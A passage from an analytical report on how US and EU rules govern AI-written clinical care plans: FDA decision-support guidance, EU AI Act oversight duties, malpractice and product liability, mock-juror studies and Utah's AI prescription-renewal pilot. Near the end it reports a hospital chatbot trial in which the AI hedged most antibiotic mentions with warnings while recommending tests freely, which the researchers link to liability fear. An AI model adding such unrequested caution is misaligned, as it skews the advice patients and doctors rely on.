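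The cognitive impairment example suggests that the FDA means something looser by "only one appropriate recommendation." The FDA places the software in that category, but the plan depends on the patient's preferences and the clinician is expected to revise it, so other plans would probably be appropriate too.

The guidance doesn't resolve this. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and an analysis in the National Law Review adds that the agency doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. In practice, companies with an obvious interest in the answer will have to make that judgement first.

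The condition would make more sense if the FDA applied it to each decision separately. The man's plan could give a single instruction to stop ibuprofen, then list the anticoagulants that suit his kidneys and a range of dates for the next visit. The doctor could then see which decisions need judgement, but the plan would be longer, and the doctor would still have to check that the choices worked together.

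### Can a busy doctor review the basis for a plan?

In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the review criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time to examine its reasoning. For other decisions, the FDA assumes in its examples that the clinician will have "sufficient time and training". That assumption can be wrong in a busy clinic even when no patient is an emergency. A doctor who receives 20 ten-part plans a day and spends one minute checking each part would need three hours and 20 minutes a day.

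The legal test is what the developer intends the software to make possible. A company can supply references, patient data and a clear explanation whether or not doctors read them. The FDA says developers may need usability tests "in some cases", but it doesn't generally expect them to measure how many errors doctors catch. This is a large gap in the rules, because physicians in the Lahore trial did much worse with flawed AI advice despite 20 hours of training.

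The review criterion also does little about omissions. If the man's record contains no recent kidney result, good software should flag that, so the doctor can order the test. But if the AI has last month's result and fails to schedule the next test, there is no recommendation for the doctor to review.

Developers can explain somewhat less under the 2026 guidance than under the 2022 version. They can summarise their general approach and should avoid overloading clinicians with information. Gonzalez and Newberger expect companies with complex or proprietary algorithms to welcome this. It may also help doctors, few of whom would read a long technical description during a visit. For an LLM, a reference beside each step, as in AMIE's plans, is probably more useful than a general account of how the model works.

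### The case for and against the looser rule

The 2022 rule could lead to poorly designed software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the rule seemed to require a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate. The FDA had relied heavily on the plural "recommendations" in the statute, which many thought went further than Congress intended. Frier Levitt, another law firm, describes the common criticism that developers had to add artificial choices to their tools. If warfarin is the only suitable drug, listing two unsuitable ones beside it gives the doctor more to read and a chance to pick the wrong one.

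Lists of options may not have given much protection anyway, because the 2022 guidance allowed software to rank them, and a hurried doctor could accept the top option as readily as a single recommendation.

Automation bias is still a risk, even though the FDA moved it to another part of the guidance. When software presents one option instead of a list, the doctor isn't reminded that alternatives exist and has to trust that the developer was right to leave them out.

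The more serious objection is that software that benefits from the policy can reach clinics without the FDA seeing any results. The agency recommends that developers describe their validation studies to clinicians, but doctors must then judge the evidence for the tool as well as its advice. Gonzalez and Newberger accept that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They also note that it made these changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

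The looser rule is reasonable for a narrow recommendation that a doctor can check against a guideline in a minute or two. It is much harder to justify for a complete plan, which rarely has only one appropriate version and takes the longest to review properly. The FDA could keep the benefit of the new policy by stating that it covers individual decisions and that a linked set of decisions needs its own evidence.

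### The FDA's next steps on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. The agency states on its page for the paper that the paper is not guidance and does not propose any policy change.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes an FDA paper that sorts software by what it does and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. The four levels of activity are giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. Autonomously prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed throat infection would rank below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

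This scale would separate the ibuprofen warning from an automatic renewal. It might not separate a one-drug recommendation from a ten-part plan, since both direct the doctor towards an action. The FDA could fix this by also considering how many linked decisions an output contains.

According to Innolitics, the paper also warns that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive. The same reasoning suggests that a line asking doctors to review a plan doesn't turn the plan into mere information, although several of the January examples include one.

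The proposed tests are more promising. They would cover the finished product as clinics use it, rather than the underlying model alone. Some would check whether the AI stays within its scope during long conversations or when users try to push it outside. Others would check for missed follow-up questions and test doses for patients with poor kidney function. Developers might then run the software in shadow mode or run a prospective study, depending on the risk.

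The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get medical software through FDA review, strongly supports this trade-off. Monitoring can catch problems that appear only after a model changes, but by then patients have been exposed to them. A developer should at least have to show before sale that its monitoring would detect a missing kidney test.

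None of this would help with software that the FDA doesn't regulate. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the FDA's paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. Even if the agency agreed, the developer of a care-plan tool outside its oversight could escape that responsibility.

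Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. Until then, the January guidance is the best indication of how the agency would treat an AI-written plan.

### The EU's oversight duty and when it starts

In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it makes recommendations for people to act on. Hospitals and other organisations that use such AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

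EU device law generally requires an independent body to assess software that informs treatment decisions before it is sold, and AI in a device that needs this assessment counts as high-risk. A doctor's review in the EU is therefore a safeguard on top of an outside assessment, whereas in the US the doctor's ability to review the advice can be a reason to require no outside assessment.

The EU's approach is safer for complete plans because it doesn't depend on the doctor catching every error. But overseers who are aware of automation bias can still be swayed by it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

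The oversight duty also doesn't apply to medical devices yet. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* sets out the dates in a 2026 amendment to the Act:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |

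The postponed duties under the EU AI Act will apply to AI medical devices that write care plans from August 2, 2028. The amendment that postponed them came into force on July 27, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Taylor Wessing explains that the EU delayed the duties because the technical standards, guidance and assessment bodies that companies need were not ready.

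MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' trade association, wanted more than a delay. It wanted the AI requirements to apply through existing device law so that companies would have one set of rules to follow. Industrial AI received an exemption from the high-risk rules, but medical devices did not. However, the European Commission will be able to limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones.

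In the meantime, a company selling such software in the EU must still comply with existing device law. But for almost two more years, the AI Act won't require the company to design the software with automation bias in mind.

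## Liability when a doctor follows or rejects an AI's plan

A patient harmed by an AI's plan can sue for compensation even if the software is not regulated as a medical device. Who pays depends on what the doctor, the hospital and the software company each did.

### Three kinds of claim

Suppose the AI's plan for the 74-year-old man is sound except for the anticoagulant dose, which is too high for his kidneys. After three weeks he has a serious bleed. In the United States he could bring three kinds of claim, mostly under state law:

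1. Malpractice, against the doctor. The man must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and injured him as a result. Each side normally calls medical experts, and a jury decides between them.
2. Negligence, against the hospital. A hospital generally answers for the mistakes of doctors it employs. It can also be at fault itself, for example if it ignored reports of wrong doses or left doctors too little time to review plans.
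3. Product liability, against the maker. The man must show that the software had a dangerous defect, or that the company failed to warn about a risk it should have known about.

Malpractice is the most familiar liability claim. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes traditional doctrine as putting liability squarely on clinicians. It argues that the law will have to spread liability more widely as AI becomes more autonomous.

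The product claim is the least certain, because US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. That may be changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app. The ruling was preliminary, and the case did not involve medical software.

Even if software counts as a product, the learned-intermediary doctrine may protect its maker. Under this doctrine, which courts developed mainly for prescription drugs, a drug company usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can pass on what matters. If courts applied it to AI, a company that had told doctors about dosing errors in patients with kidney disease could argue that it owed the man no separate warning. The doctrine generally doesn't excuse a defective design, and it makes little sense when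 no doctor stands between the software and the patient.

A jury can also divide the fault. Suppose it puts the man's losses at $100,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the doctor, 25% to the hospital, 15% to the maker and 10% to the man, who kept taking ibuprofen after the doctor told him to stop. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules that turn these percentages into payments. Most states would reduce his compensation to $90,000, while a few would give him nothing because he was partly to blame. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so he would lose $15,000 if the maker were bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, he could collect the whole $90,000 from the hospital alone.

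### One wrong dose, four situations

The best defendant for the man to sue depends on what the doctor did with the plan. The table is based on general legal principles, which courts have rarely applied to AI-written plans.

| What the doctor did | Claim against the doctor | Claim against the hospital | Claim against the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the plan with the wrong dose | Strong | Strong if it employs the doctor or rushed the review | Possible, but the maker will blame the doctor |
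| Edited the plan but left the wrong dose | Strong, with less excuse | Much the same | Somewhat weaker |
| Rejected a correct dose for a wrong one | Strong | Strong if it employs the doctor | Very weak |
| Never saw the plan | Uncertain | Strong if it let the AI act without review | Strongest of the four |

A doctor who signed the plan unchanged can't defend the dose simply by pointing to the AI. The jury would ask whether a careful doctor would have checked the dose against the patient's kidney results, and for an anticoagulant, a careful doctor usually would. One physician interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) had testified in a malpractice case in which a doctor consulted a colleague and departed from professional guidelines. The interviewee thought departing from guidelines on an AI's advice carried the same legal risk.

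If the doctor replaced the AI's choice of painkiller but left the wrong dose unchanged, the edit would show that they had opened the plan and thought about the drugs. That would make it harder to argue that nobody could have noticed the error. The maker could also argue that the doctor had adopted the plan as their own. If the AI instead introduced the wrong dose while updating the rest of the plan after the edit, the doctor's lawyer would want a record of every version to show this.

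A doctor who replaced the AI's correct dose with a higher one is in a worse position, because the patient's lawyer could show the jury what the AI had proposed. The doctor might still win by showing a good reason for the change, such as a newer kidney test result, especially if they had written it down at the time.

If the doctor never saw the plan, liability depends largely on why. A doctor who was supposed to read it and didn't may have been negligent for that reason alone. If the clinic had let the AI act by itself, the patient would have more reason to sue the clinic and the AI company, and the company could hardly claim that a doctor was there to receive its warnings.

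### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors might judge a doctor who used AI. The researchers recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks and met the other conditions.

Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

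Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The table groups the ratings by the dose the doctor gave, with higher scores meaning a more reasonable decision:

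| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.

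In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68 points. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice scored slightly lower than one who followed its advice to give five times that dose.

Participants rated the doctor highest when the AI recommended standard care, but when the two conflicted, choosing standard care was not clearly safer for the doctor. These results only partly support a common piece of legal advice. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes legal scholars who argue that the "safest" way to use medical AI is to confirm decisions that already meet the standard of care.

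Tacconelli and colleagues describe their US results as a replication, and the four ratings did fall in the same order as in 2020. But the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of the 2020 effect. People may have become more aware that AI makes mistakes, or the change may reflect differences in the samples and the wording of the question. Among German physicians, the AI's agreement made a significant difference only when the doctor gave the nonstandard dose.

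Both experiments used the same short story and left out the competing experts a real jury would hear. The nonstandard dose was also a deliberate, personalised choice, and jurors might be less forgiving of a doctor who approved an anticoagulant dose that was simply too high for the patient's kidneys. Because every version included an AI, neither experiment can show whether a doctor would have been safer from liability without one.

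### When a radiologist misses what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues made that comparison in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

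| The AI's role | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Missing a bleed was much harder for a radiologist to defend when an AI had found it than when no AI was used. Bernstein suggests that people may assume AI is nearly always right. Telling participants the AI's error rate made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

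If we treat the figures as the chances of losing a case, we can roughly calculate when AI would increase a radiologist's legal risk. If the AI had flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds that radiologists still missed, the average missed bleed would be harder to defend than before the hospital bought the AI. But the AI should also reduce the number of missed bleeds. If it cut them by more than a quarter, radiologists would lose fewer cases overall, even if it had flagged every bleed they still missed.

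The same team then tested whether people judge a radiologist differently for reading a scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% decided the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

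That is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI, although the two figures come from different experiments that asked slightly different questions. Forming their own view before seeing the AI's answer may therefore give doctors some legal protection, as well as something to compare that answer with. It also takes time, and the second look did not help the patient in the story.

### Why disagreeing with a care plan could be risky

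Baird told Penn State that these attitudes discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, because "this will be used against you" if they are wrong. Radiologists may order extra scans to protect themselves, and patients bear the worry, discomfort and some of the cost.

A care plan gives doctors many more chances to disagree with the AI than a flagged finding does. Suppose a doctor reviews 20 plans a day and changes one decision in every fourth plan. Over 220 working days, that would create 1,100 records of the doctor overruling the AI. Most of the changes might be sensible, but if a patient sued over an injury, the lawyers would focus on the change that came before it.

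Fear of being sued adds to automation bias by giving doctors another reason to accept a doubtful recommendation, although signing off on a wrong dose can also lead to a claim.

Doctors already worry about liability both when they follow an AI's advice and when they reject it. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) were concerned about relying on AI without thinking critically, which could amount to negligence. One also worried about the legal effect of recording whether they accepted or rejected its advice. Another said that following the hospital's own guidelines "protects you from liability", so software that shows those guidelines beside its recommendation could make it easier for doctors to disagree with the AI at less legal risk.

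A short note explaining each important change would also help. "Lower dose because of yesterday's kidney result" takes a few seconds to type and shows that the doctor considered the AI's advice and had grounds to reject it. But asking for a reason every time could backfire. Prescribers in Alabama often picked meaningless reasons for overriding alerts, and one of those would look bad in court.

### Few rulings and scattered state laws

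Real cases offer little guidance so far. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts had not worked out whether the company behind a prescribing AI shares the doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Most malpractice cases settle before trial, but the mock-juror studies may still matter to them because lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to do.

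State laws passed in 2025 and 2026 cover only parts of the problem:

- Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment, provided that they review the records it creates. A patient's lawyer could use that duty as evidence of what a careful doctor does.
- California's Assembly Bill 489, signed in October 2025, bars AI developers from implying that their system provides care from a licensed professional. Licensing boards can investigate violations.
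- Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between developers and the organisations that use their systems, according to how much each was to blame. It does so only for claims under the state's discrimination law, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary dosing error.

None of these laws settles how a doctor, a hospital and a software company should share liability for a flawed plan that the doctor signed.

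A doctor who reviews and signs an AI's plan is probably still providing the kind of professional service that malpractice insurance covers. It is less certain that the same policy covers an AI that acts without review. A clinic should ask its insurer for a written answer about coverage before it expands what the AI may do.

### Who answers for a renewal in Utah

The first phase of Utah's pilot is legally the simplest because a doctor approves each renewal. In later phases, a patient may have a claim over a prescription that no doctor saw beforehand.

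Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have, so they can sue Doctronic if a renewal harms them. The company must cover any claims against two state agencies that arise from its work under the agreement. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* accurately describes such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability".

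The state has promised not to discipline the doctor named on the prescription, but that doesn't stop a patient from suing. The promise also applies only if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or with another health care provider. A doctor who phoned a patient about a worrying answer could therefore lose the protection, even though the call made the renewal safer.

The contract requires Doctronic to have enough financial resources to run the service responsibly, but it doesn't require insurance. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it has a malpractice policy covering the AI. The company doesn't appear to have publicly disclosed the policy's limits or exclusions, or whether the policy protects the named doctors.

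The limits matter because an AI can repeat one mistake across many patients, while a doctor who made a similar mistake would usually harm fewer people before someone noticed. Suppose a policy paid at most $3 million a year and a software update led to dangerous renewals for 30 people. If the company had no other money, the patients would receive an average of $100,000 each, which might not cover the cost of a serious bleed or stroke.

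In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen argues that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. It wants the pilot suspended and opposes AI renewals without clear physician accountability. The criticism is only partly fair to this contract, which leaves Doctronic open to lawsuits. But a lawsuit achieves little if the company can't pay, so the state should require minimum insurance before renewals go out without prior review.

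The State of Utah slides report that the pilot's terms now include changes "to clarify liability" but do not describe them. The slides also list liability among the policy questions still to examine.

### The EU makes it easier to sue the maker

European patients will soon have a clearer claim against software companies. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). It treats software, including AI, as a product. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, patients can also claim for psychological harm.

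Under these rules, the man with the bleed wouldn't have to prove that the company had been careless. He would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect injured him. That could still be very hard with an LLM, because the company holds most of the evidence. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes two forms of help:

- Access to evidence. Once the man has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material, such as a log showing which kidney result the AI used. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective.
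- Presumptions. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the man shows they are likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

One wrong dose would not automatically prove a defect. The directive's test is the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts will have to decide what that means for software known to make occasional mistakes. They might compare its error rate with that of doctors or competing products. An AI that regularly failed to account for kidney results would be much easier to call defective than one that misread a single unusual record.

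The doctor's signature gives the maker less protection under the directive than it might in the United States. Under Article 13, another person's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient, although the maker may be able to recover some of the money from that person. The directive covers products, so claims against the doctor for negligent care still depend on national law.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older software stays under the previous rules, though a later update that substantially changes it could count as a new product.

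Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law, and some may well be late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that about a third of them had published draft bills. A patient generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the man might have to bring his claim under the old law, which was written with physical goods in mind.

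### Does a signature make the doctor a scapegoat?

A doctor who signs plans too complex to check may be blamed for errors they had little chance of preventing. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the person nearest the machine protects the system by absorbing the blame.

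Nguyen and colleagues found some evidence that blame can move in this way. They asked 199 US adults to divide fault in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, for example through a weight-loss plan. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the blame again among the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the victim. Depending on the counting method, blame shifted to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI.

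None of the cases involved a doctor. In a clinic, the doctor would be the user, so a jury annoyed with the AI could blame the doctor, or a patient who forgot to mention a medicine.

A doctor's signature on an AI's plan gives the patient one identifiable person who must explain the decision and can lose their licence over it. Without a signature, the hospital could blame the software company, the company could blame the hospital's records, and an injured patient might spend years finding out whom to sue. Personal responsibility also gives the doctor a reason to read the plan.

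A doctor can be answerable to the patient, and owe him an explanation and a prompt correction, while the hospital and the AI's maker pay much of the compensation. The doctor's share should depend on what they could have found. With the kidney results on the screen and 15 minutes for the review, a doctor should catch a wrong dose of a common anticoagulant. If the clinic allows three minutes for a ten-part plan, the doctor has 18 seconds for each decision, and much of the fault belongs to whoever set that time limit.

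Makers should also bear some liability because they are best placed to fix repeated errors. If an AI gives the same wrong dose in 500 clinics, each doctor may see the mistake only once, while the company can find the pattern and correct it everywhere. A company has less reason to look for such patterns if it expects doctors to pay every claim.

Too much liability could make an AI's advice worse. In a trial covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients offered it were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription and 2.7 points more likely to have a test. The researchers link this pattern to developers'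 fear of lawsuits, since a harmful drug recommendation can lead to a claim, while patients and insurers pay for an unnecessary test. Some of the caution may have been good medicine, but an AI that wrote whole care plans this way could be expensive.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The patient could then collect full compensation from any careless party able to pay. But a doctor with a small share of the fault could have to pay the full amount if the AI's maker had gone bankrupt, so the rule would work better if makers had to carry insurance.

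When hospitals buy care-plan software, they can require the company to pay for harm from errors that a doctor could not reasonably have found in the time allowed for review. They can do this without waiting for legislators to change the rules. The patient could still sue the doctor, the hospital or the company, and the company would have a financial reason to ask how long the review takes.
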